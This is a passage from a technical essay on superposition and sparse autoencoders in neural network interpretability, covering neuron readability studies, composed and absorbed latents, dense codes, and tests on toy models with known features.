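Yıldırım also describes the representations as sparse. If they are, the networks belong in the upper left cell of the earlier table, with few features in total and few active at once, and the study is an example of little superposition rather than of a dense code.

Even the sparsity is uncertain, because L0 depended heavily on the penalty Yıldırım chose. On one dataset of electrical transformer temperatures, the largest dictionary had about eight of its 128 latents active at the penalty used for the main tests, but about 70 when the penalty was a hundred times weaker. In the smallest dictionary, with 16 latents, the same change raised the number from about four to 15. These figures describe the autoencoder's settings and don't measure how many features the network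 itself uses at once.

The three signs are also weaker evidence than they appear. A flat result across dictionary sizes could mean that there are few features to find, or that the forecast depends little on the details of this layer. Yıldırım checked that the layer affects the forecasts by setting its activations to zero, but a forecast can depend on the layer without needing an exact copy of its activations. The larger dictionaries did copy the activations more accurately in every case, in one case halving the error. But a larger dictionary could also help on a network without superposition, since extra latents can split one feature into narrower versions.

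The dead latents cause a more awkward problem. By Yıldırım's reasoning, a large dictionary with most of its latents in use suggests superposition, and most of the datasets produced such a dictionary. Yıldırım replies that activity alone proves little, because the additional latents did not improve the forecasts. That is fair, but then a low share of dead latents cannot count against superposition, and a high share is weak evidence too, because latents often die from faults in training. The signs can also conflict badly. For traffic at one forecasting distance, two thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, yet that dictionary cut the damage to the forecasts from 2.99% to 1.23%.

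Strengthening latents does not distinguish the possibilities well either. A network with a few clean features and no superposition should respond strongly when one of them is made five times stronger. A weak response suggests that the latents are not important units of the computation, or that many units contribute and no single one matters much. Both can happen with or without superposition. The response was also not negligible. For electricity use at one distance, the average shift was 0.061, almost a quarter of the average forecast error of 0.262.

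Running the same three tests on a toy network with known superposition would show what a positive result looks like. For now, the best support for Yıldırım's conclusion is that such small networks and linear models perform so well. The conclusion applies to these benchmarks, not to forecasting in general. Yıldırım notes that other researchers have found interpretable features in Chronos-T5-Large and Chronos-2, two large forecasting models trained on many kinds of data.

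### Readable neurons in larger models

Even if small language models have superposition, large ones might have less of it because they have more room. Research from 2026 on neurons in larger language models seems to support this, although most of it measures how readable the neurons are rather than superposition itself.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. They wanted to know how few of these units the model needs for a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after "the parents". They estimated each unit's effect on the choice, kept the units with the largest effects and replaced the rest with their average values. A set of units that preserves the behaviour this way is called a circuit.

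About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's choice of verb almost completely, and replacing their activations with averages almost eliminated it. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they used the feed-forward layer's output as the neuron baseline, and that output already mixes the neurons together. Circuits built from the outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap between neurons and latents.

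The researchers then examined how a chat-trained version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found groups of neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing one neuron associated with capitals made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 examples.

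These results make neurons a serious alternative to latents for tracing a computation. But they do not show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that helps with verbs in one sentence could do something unrelated in another.

Cammarata makes the stronger claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original version were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. If the original neurons had been uninterpretable because the network was too small, changing the architecture without making it larger should not have made them interpretable.

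The evidence for language models comes mainly from the audits mentioned earlier, which estimated that about 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL and 90% in Qwen3-32B have one main meaning. About another 7% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations count. For instance, the neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

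The audits do not show that size caused the rise from 70% to 90%, because the two models also differ in age, architecture and training data. In addition, a neuron with one meaning on each side counts as two clean units in the Qwen3-32B figure.

It is also hard to decide when two meanings are related. In an example quoted by thezvi, Cammarata found a neuron in a leading language model that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded text and on some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the strings and found words containing "pr". Anyone can check this kind of link, unlike a loose description such as "things that are pointed".

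Neel Nanda thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic and, according to IBTimes UK, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also points out that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, a problem that better labels would not solve. In the example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Superposition describes this possibility, in which a concept lies in a combination of neurons and reading them one at a time can miss it, even when each has a sensible label.

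Goodfire published a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each token's chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

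The paper's claim is more modest than the essay's. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and argue that most have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. Their 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because random text seldom contains anything close to a neuron's subject, so even a vague description would often be enough to tell the passages apart.

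The paper's sparsity figures come from a single model, so they cannot show whether sparsity changes with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, the required share of neurons fell as the models grew. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needed 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest, with 27 billion, needed 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has far more neurons in total.

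So the smaller language models use a larger share of their neurons at once. This could mean that they have more superposition, with each feature spread over many neurons. It could also mean that more of their features are active at a time, or that their neurons have broader meanings. Counting active neurons can't distinguish between these explanations.

inneratom-ai also questions how much of the tidiness comes from the experts. Each expert receives only the tokens that the model routes to it, so its neurons see a narrower range of text. In two models of this kind, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The same test remains to be done on the model that Goodfire studied.

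Evidence from neurons' effects is more favourable to Cammarata. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what these additions mean for the model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron's effect on the output is simple to describe, even though its inputs make it look polysemantic.

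### Why clean neurons do not settle the matter

Even if Cammarata is right that almost every neuron in a feed-forward layer has one meaning, the residual stream could still be full of superposition. Single-meaning neurons would make this more likely.

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension, so their directions have to overlap. Many neurons may write the same concept, and later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote. But the stream would be in superposition if just 1,601 of the neurons wrote different concepts that it could still represent.

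Counting this way also changes the conclusion about size, since a larger model may have less superposition among its tokens and more among the concepts that its neurons compute. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. Both have four neurons per residual stream dimension in each layer, so the total number of neurons per dimension rises from 48 to 192. The number of tokens per dimension falls, because GPT-2 XL has the same vocabulary and a wider stream.

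The distinction also limits what we can conclude from PatchTST. Yıldırım studied only the neurons of the feed-forward layer, where superposition is least likely because that layer has the most room. Finding no strong superposition there is therefore weak evidence about the residual stream, which is half as wide in those networks. Yıldırım, however, argues that the finding is informative because the feed-forward layer has the most room.

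Readable neurons also don't directly help researchers interpret the residual stream, because its individual axes have no special meaning. The factor of 100 that Arora and colleagues found shows the difference. The neurons and the layer's output carry closely related information, but the output is far harder to break into a few important parts along its own axes.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, makes a similar distinction in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He describes feed-forward layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream to need a different tool that looks for groups of directions instead of single ones.

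For sparse autoencoders, the choice of layer matters as well as the size of the subject model. An autoencoder trained on feed-forward neurons is useful only if it provides something the neurons don't, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did not produce smaller circuits than the neurons did. The residual stream has no ready-made units, so researchers still need a method of finding the directions that matter there.

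## What a sparse autoencoder does to a dense code

A sparse autoencoder can copy a dense code perfectly and still return the wrong features. The cause is the pressure towards few active latents.

### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

Take a layer that represents two features along perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, with strengths a₁ and a₂. Two other directions, at 45 degrees to these, describe every activation just as well:

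g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ = [(a₁ + a₂)/√2] g₁ + [(a₁ − a₂)/√2] g₂

Any other angle would also work. A code is identifiable if it is the only one that fits both the data and the assumptions, apart from reordering the latents. Here, without assumptions, infinitely many codes reconstruct the data with zero error.

The L1 penalty favors whichever set of directions has coefficients with the smaller total absolute value. When only the first feature is on, at strength 1, this total is 1 for the true directions and 1.41 for the tilted ones. When both features are on at strength 1, the totals are 2 and 1.41. The penalty therefore favors the true directions if the features rarely occur together, and the tilted ones if they usually do.

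Mathematicians have worked out how sparse is sparse enough in some cases. One theorem, by Donoho and Elad, is among those that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso review in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026). Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in a dictionary, measured as a cosine. If an activation is a sum of k of these directions, no other sum of k or fewer can produce it as long as

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

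With a largest overlap of 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active features. This is a worst-case bound, and recovery often succeeds with more. But the guarantee assumes that the dictionary is known, whereas an autoencoder has to learn it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that whether trained dictionaries meet such conditions is poorly understood. It adds that the usual one-pass encoder is probably too simple to find the sparsest code even for a known dictionary.

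### Two features, each on half the time

Suppose features A and B lie along the two axes of a plane. Each is on half the time, independently of the other, and has the value 1 when it is on. The four possible activations are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and each occurs on a quarter of inputs. A dictionary with the two true directions reconstructs all four exactly. Its expected L1 penalty and expected L0 are both 1.00.

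Now add a third latent of length one that points halfway between the axes, at (1,1)/√2. It can copy the activation (1,1) alone, with a value of √2, or 1.41, where the two true latents need a total of 2. The expected cost becomes

¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1.414 = 0.854

L0 falls to 0.75 and the reconstruction is still exact, so training now favours the third latent. This is a composed latent, meaning it stands for a combination of features.

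An ordinary encoder can compute this solution with the three latents ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and √2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first now means "A without B" instead of "A". Adjusting λ, the weight of the penalty, does not help, because even allowing for the shrinkage described earlier, the composed latent lowers the loss at every λ for which the latents for A and B fire at all.

If each feature is on with probability p, the composed latent reduces the penalty by 0.586p², out of a total of 2p. The table compares two densities. Its last two rows give the average squared error of a TopK autoencoder that may use one latent per input.

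| | Each feature on 50% of the time | Each feature on 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost, true latents only | 1.00 | 0.02000 |
| L1 cost with the composed latent | 0.854 | 0.01994 |
| Saving in L1 | 14.6% | 0.3% |
| L0, true latents only | 1.00 | 0.0200 |
| L0 with the composed latent | 0.75 | 0.0199 |
| TopK error, true latents only | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| TopK error with the composed latent | 0 | 0 |

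TopK has no L1 penalty, but it has the same problem. If only one latent can be active at a time, the true dictionary has to drop a feature whenever both features are on. The composed latent removes that error completely. Even with only two latents, a TopK autoencoder gets its lowest error from a wrong dictionary. At 50% density, the best dictionary leaves one latent on its axis and tilts the other about 32 degrees towards it. At 1% density, the best tilt is about half a degree.

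Composed latents reduce the total L1 penalty by a fraction equal to 0.29 times the probability that one feature is on given that the other is. For independent features, this probability is p. For features that tend to occur together, it can be large even if both are rare, so a sparse code can still contain composed latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle".

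### How the combinations multiply

Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the same reasoning applies to any number of features. Whenever an activation makes two latents fire, one new latent pointing straight at the activation could reconstruct it with less total activity, because a straight line is shorter than a route with a corner. If the dictionary is large enough, adding such latents keeps lowering the loss until there is one for every direction from the autoencoder's learned centre to an activation.

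The centre makes the two-feature example worse. Dorrell finds that when the L1 penalty has a small weight, the best centre is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. For the four activations above, this is the middle of the square. Four latents, each pointing from there to one corner, lower the L1 penalty from 0.854 to 0.707, but none of them points along A or B.

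Ten independent features, each on half the time, form 1,023 non-empty combinations. With the centre at zero, a dictionary with one latent per combination cuts the average L1 penalty from 5.00 to 2.20 and the average L0 from 5 to just under 1. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined had 4,096 latents, enough for all of these combinations. Twenty such features form over a million combinations, too many for that dictionary, but splitting the features into two groups of ten requires only 2,046 latents and still cuts the average L1 penalty from 10.0 to 4.4.

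Limited width helps protect a sparse code from latents that stand for combinations of features. If 100 independent features are each on 1% of the time, a latent for one pair fires on one input in 10,000 and lowers the loss only slightly when it does. A latent for a single feature that the dictionary still lacks would fire a hundred times as often. A small model with a dense code and a wide dictionary doesn't have this protection, because the true features use only a few latents and leave the rest free for combinations.

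### Composed features in a toy network

Anders and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using a network whose features they had chosen. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, just as a coloured shape has one colour and one shape. All four combinations were equally common, so every feature was on half the time.

The network compressed the four features into two dimensions. It gave each pair its own axis and stored the two members in opposite directions. This is superposition in a dense code, which should be rare. It works here because the two members of a pair never occur together.

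The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations. When the two features active in an input always had equal strength, the autoencoders strongly favoured directions between the axes, each pointing at one combination. Only one of the five runs they show in detail found even one true feature. The autoencoders found the combinations even more cleanly when the researchers let the two strengths vary independently. This counts against the objection that the combinations are simply the natural units of data in which features never appear alone or in varying proportions.

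That second result is odd, and the researchers thought so too. The loss alone does not seem to explain it. The composed directions lower the L1 penalty by 29% when strengths are equal, but by only about 6% when strengths are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Varying the learning rate and the penalty weight, each over a hundredfold range, did not help much. In the equal-strength case, only one combination of settings gave a mostly correct dictionary.

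They also tried a remedy suggested by Demian Till, which adds a penalty on the cosine similarity between latents. One version had no effect because the four composed directions are the true ones rotated by 45 degrees, so the cosines between them are identical. A version that used absolute values either left the result unchanged or made some latents collapse onto each other.

In the final test, 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More autoencoders found the true features, but not reliably. For features of equal strength, the penalty in this test would average 1.25 per input with four true latents and 1.41 with four composed ones, so it no longer favours the composed latents. Some of the failures therefore probably come from training that gets stuck.

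The experiment is a special case because its two pairs give equal numbers of features and combinations, four of each. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features and 100 combinations, with each combination much rarer than any single feature. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true features as the sets grow, but left testing this for later work.

### Too few active latents, or too few latents

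Researchers usually set L0 without knowing how many features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the effect of choosing the wrong value. One of their toy data sets had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 set to 2 recovered all five features exactly. The researchers started another from the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the common feature. When the researchers made the correlation negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of it. In a language model, the latent for French poetry could similarly include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

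In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers set L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had 4.88, so a researcher comparing the two on reconstruction would reject the correct one. Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct. Autoencoders that began with L0 too high recovered when the researchers lowered it during training, but those that began with it too low never fully recovered when it was raised.

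These tests also show that density alone does not make the method fail. The autoencoder found features that were on 40% of the time. But it had exactly one latent for each feature, so none were left over for composed latents, and it had the right L0. A researcher studying an unknown model knows neither the number of features nor the right L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right L0 by training autoencoders at several L0 values and measuring how much the dictionary directions overlap on average. Mixed latents share components, so the overlap should be smallest near the right value, as it was in the toy data. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 under 100. The overlap can be flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

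A dictionary with too few latents also mixes correlated features, a fault called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trained a narrow autoencoder on two features. The second feature was on 20% of the time when the first was on and 10% of the time when it was off. With a weak L1 penalty, the latent for the first feature included part of the second. Either a penalty a hundred times stronger or a dictionary with room for both features prevented this. Widening the dictionary therefore prevents hedging, but on a dense code it also makes room for composed latents.

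### Absorption as a special case

Absorption, in which a "punctuation" latent fails to activate on commas, follows from the same arithmetic. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on four features, and it recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with a second, more general one, the autoencoder merged the general feature into the specific feature's latent, and the general latent no longer activated on those inputs. The specific feature was active 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a dense code.

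They traced a case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". That component was large enough to matter because the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the general one normally would. With the component removed, the "short" latent had almost no effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

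Dorrell shows that the objective makes this unavoidable. An optimal L1 dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires only when another latent fires, such as a "labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" does. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents from an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations on its training text, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The absence of nested concepts from a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the subject model lacks them.

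### The theory of extreme sparsity

The composed latents above arise even when all feature directions are perpendicular. Superposition adds another difficulty, because features that are active together can cancel before they reach the autoencoder. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*.

One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first lies along one axis, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with exactly the right directions assigns them strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

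Cui and colleagues prove that the right directions give the lowest reconstruction error when the overlapping features are arranged as opposite pairs or regular polygons. But the readings are accurate only if overlapping features are rarely on together. As the chance that any given feature is on approaches zero, almost every input has at most one feature on, so the solution becomes unique (with as many latents as features) and the readings become exact.

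They conclude that full recovery is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. That conclusion is too strong as a general statement, because the proof covers only a simplified autoencoder without shifts or an L1 penalty. In the pentagon example, a shift was enough to remove false readings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoder recovered dense features that did not overlap. The theory does establish that some dense codes in superposition have lost information that no choice of dictionary directions can recover.

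Their remedy is to weight the reconstruction error so that entries of the activation that mix many features count less than cleaner ones. Because nobody knows in advance which entries are clean, they use each entry's variance as a guide. On synthetic data, this improved recovery when the features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, they based the weights on the variance of the latents, and the average score of the latents' labels rose by 3.8 percentage points. The synthetic result is more convincing, since a composed latent can also have an accurate label.

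### Animal names in place of measurements

A well-known thought experiment extends the problem to continuous quantities. In it, a model draws any animal a user names. Its early layers turn the request into about fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers alone. Every drawing uses all fifty, so the code is dense, and there are far fewer features than dimensions.

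An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably return latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider one might add "fat giraffe". The labels would be accurate, and turning up the giraffe latent would produce giraffes. But the later layers have no unit for giraffes. They draw from the fifty numbers, and the right settings could make them draw a unicorn even if the model had never encountered one. The latents would therefore describe what people ask the model to draw rather than how it draws.

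The usual reply is that a large language model handles thousands of subjects, and any one passage involves only a few. Even if the model uses a dense code for animals, that code is inactive while it processes tax law, so the features are sparse over the whole range of text. The dictionary also has to cover all the other subjects, so fifty latents that fire together may be a better use of space than a thousand latents for particular animals.

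This reply is reasonable for general language models, but not very reassuring for a small transformer trained for one task. Such a model is much closer to the animal-drawing one, and a dictionary of ordinary width has plenty of room for names.

The thought experiment also suggests a limit on what good reconstruction proves. The animal latents would copy the activations well simply because requests for the same animal produce similar activations. K-means clustering relies on the same similarity. It sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average, like an autoencoder with an L0 of 1 and a fixed strength for each latent. In informal tests on a language model with 70 million parameters, k-means with thousands of groups accounted for 72% to 87% of the variance in the activations. Autoencoders with the same number of latents often exceed 90%, but they use many latents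 per input.

The difference suggests that combining latents captures something that grouping misses. But most of what an autoencoder reconstructs could come from clusters in the data, so a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that the subject model adds up sparse features.

### Curves cut into pieces

Many continuous quantities lie along a curve, such as the loop for the days of the week mentioned earlier. Four latents can reproduce a circle of radius 1 exactly, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. Their average L1 penalty is 1.27, compared with 1.07 for seven evenly spaced latents and 1.02 for twelve. Dividing the circle among more latents therefore always lowers the penalty, but by less each time.

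Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold, meaning a curved structure with few dimensions, such as a loop or the surface of a sphere. In "capture", the same small group of latents fires everywhere on the manifold and serves as its coordinates. In "shattering", each latent covers its own patch. "Dilution" lies between the two, with many latents that partly overlap. On synthetic data that mixed circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, they produced all three by changing the number of active latents, and capture was best at an intermediate number.

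They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. The autoencoders needed many more latents to rebuild a curve than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they fired once a decade, while others carried information about the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are sensible, but neither shows that the model represents temperature as a continuous scale.

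An autoencoder's design also affects which concepts it finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU latents work best when a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. TopK latents can separate concepts by angle, but suit concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Trying several designs may therefore reveal concepts that one design misses, but designs that share an assumption can fail in the same way.

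Some of the structure can be recovered afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to fire together or exclude one another, adjusting for how often each fired. They recovered known curves for temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call the approach a workaround because many latents belong to several structures.

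### Dense latents as a warning sign

Autoencoders sometimes show that part of a code is dense. Although training favours rare activity, many dictionaries contain latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these latents are features rather than the training faults researchers often suspected.

In one experiment, researchers removed from Gemma-2-2B's activations every direction covered by an autoencoder's dense latents. A new autoencoder trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations.

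Some of them tracked the position of a word in its sentence or paragraph. Others related to parts of speech, the first letter of the next token, or how uncertain the model was about that token. A language model could use all of this information on nearly every word. Sun and colleagues could not fully explain them all, and some seemed to stand for different topics in different passages.

Most of the densest latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A latent cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. Dorrell derives when a pair is better than one latent for a single quantity under a weak L1 penalty. If the quantity is above its minimum less than half the time, one latent is best. Otherwise two are best, one for values above the median and one for values below it. In both cases each latent fires at most half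 the time, which also explains why Sun and colleagues found no latents that fired on more than half of tokens.

A researcher can therefore look for opposite pairs and treat each as one scale. This works well for a single dense quantity among sparse features, but it is less reliable when several dense features occur together. In the two-feature example with the centre in the middle of the square, the four latents also form two opposite pairs. These pairs are correct evidence of a dense code, but they lie along the diagonals instead of the true axes. With ten features and one latent per combination, each latent fires on only one input in 1,024, and the dictionary looks entirely sparse. Dense latents are therefore good evidence of a dense code, but a dense code can also produce a dictionary without any.

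### Methods that do not need sparsity

Other methods don't assume sparsity but make different assumptions. They include principal component analysis (PCA), described earlier; independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose readings are statistically independent; and supervised probes, which are simple detectors that researchers fit to labelled examples.

| Method | What it assumes | Result for the two features that are each on half the time |
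|---|---|---|
| PCA | Features are perpendicular and vary by different amounts | Finds the plane but not the axes, because A and B vary equally |
| ICA | Features are independent, at most one follows a bell curve, and there are no more features than dimensions | Finds both axes |
| Supervised probe | Somebody has chosen the concept and labelled examples of it | Finds A or B if somebody has labelled it |

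PCA is a useful first check on a small model. In the animal-drawing example, it would show that the activations vary in only about fifty dimensions, which is a reason to doubt a dictionary with thousands of latents. This would not prove that the code is dense, because many sparse features could also share fifty dimensions. PCA can also reveal curves. Bhalla and colleagues used it to display loops and arcs that were not visible in single latents, but they had chosen inputs that differed mainly in one concept, so they already knew what to look for.

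ICA is the closest match to a dense code with few features, because it separates features by independence rather than rarity. It fails if the features are strongly related, as an animal's size and weight would be. The standard version also cannot find more features than there are dimensions, so it does not suit a code in superposition.

Linear probes work on both sparse and dense codes. In Chanin and colleagues' test of detecting first letters, no autoencoder latent matched a linear probe. But a probe can detect a concept that the subject model never uses, if the activations contain enough information to work it out. For example, a probe for "giraffe" would succeed on the animal-drawing model. The direction that best separates two classes can also differ from the feature's own direction, because a probe tilts away from other features that overlap with the one it is meant to detect. If those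 other features occur equally often in both classes, the difference between the classes' average activations gives the feature's direction without the tilt.

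## Tests on small models where the right concepts are known

The faults described so far come from arithmetic and a few tiny examples. To learn how often trained autoencoders have them, researchers need a subject model whose features they already know. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model or a forecasting network like PatchTST, so tests on those rely on indirect evidence. In a small model, researchers can build the features in by hand or work them out from the rules of a game, then mark each latent right or wrong.

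Researchers can also look for the cause of a wrong answer. The code may be too dense for the method, or training may have missed a good dictionary. Sometimes the dictionary is good but the score is inaccurate.

### Scoring a dictionary

Most tests compare directions. The cosine similarity between a latent's direction and a feature's direction is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For n features with directions fᵢ and a dictionary with directions wⱼ, the mean max cosine similarity is

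MMCS = (1/n) × [maxⱼ(f₁ · wⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(fₙ · wⱼ)]

One way to score a sparse autoencoder is to find the latent closest to each known feature and average the similarities. Two features can match the same latent, so some researchers require one-to-one matching.

Whether a cosine counts as high depends on the number of dimensions. In eight dimensions, 128 random directions will typically include one with a cosine of about 0.83 to any given feature, ignoring the sign. In 768 dimensions, the highest cosine is typically only about 0.14, even with 4,096 random directions.

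Other scores measure whether a latent fires at the right times. Precision is the share of its firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent that is always right when it fires, but misses 40% of the feature's appearances, has an F1 of 0.75.

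### Early success on sparse data

In 2022, before the method was widely known, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture tested it on invented activations. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes data with twice as many features as dimensions and only a few features active at a time, so the features were sparse and in superposition, as the method assumes. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

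An autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered almost all the true directions. This mildly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well with the wrong features. That did happen when the penalty was too weak, but penalties across an almost tenfold range worked. Dictionaries up to eight times wider than necessary also recovered nearly all the directions, although they needed stronger penalties. Extra width did less harm here than it would in a dense code.

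The researchers then tried a small six-layer language model. They didn't know its true features, so they checked whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same directions, reasoning that dictionaries were unlikely to agree unless they were correct. The results differed enough from those on invented data that the researchers called for further experiments.

Other researchers soon repeated the work on a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream, training autoencoders on the 128 neurons of one feed-forward layer. Most latents in a 512-latent dictionary had near-identical counterparts in larger dictionaries. Most latents in a 2,048-latent dictionary had no such counterpart in a 4,096-latent one, though many of the unmatched latents were never active. The similarities fell into two clusters, one close to 1 and the other around 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions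 would give.

The first cluster shows that training finds some directions repeatedly, but not that the transformer uses them. In the toy network of Anders and colleagues described earlier, separate runs repeatedly found composed latents because these gave a lower loss. The replication could not show whether this transformer's code was sparse or dense, so it tests only consistency.

### A good dictionary that training misses

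An autoencoder can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its one-pass encoder activates the wrong latents. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested the dictionary and the encoder separately. They invented between 50 and 10,000 concepts and put them in superposition by mixing them into fewer dimensions, usually with ten concepts active at a time. In a typical small version, 100 concepts shared 47 dimensions and the code was fairly sparse.

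They also held back certain combinations of concepts. During training, the first concept appeared with only half of the others, and in the test it appeared with the other half. An autoencoder that had merged the first concept with the concepts it appeared with in training would do badly on the test.

For comparison, they used FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse code separately for each activation and improves its answer over many steps. Given the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size. It began to succeed once the number of dimensions passed roughly

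2k ln(n/k)

for n concepts with k active. With 100 concepts and ten active, that is 46 dimensions. The information was therefore present in the activations, and superposition had not destroyed it.

The researchers then ran FISTA with the dictionaries that autoencoders had learned. For most designs this hardly improved recovery, the correlation between the latents' values and the concepts' true strengths, which stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and small corrections to the dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, since no search can make up for wrong directions.

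The details support a narrower conclusion. With 100 concepts, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90% of their latents on each input, although only ten concepts were present. They were barely sparse, probably because the sparsity penalty in training was too weak. Conjecture's experiments had already shown that a weak penalty gives good reconstruction but wrong features. The researchers varied the penalty that FISTA used after training, but this cannot repair a dictionary trained with too weak a penalty.

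TopK, which fixes the number of active latents, did much better at this size. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with TopK's dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87. TopK's own encoder was weaker than its dictionary, as only about half of the latents it activated were the right ones.

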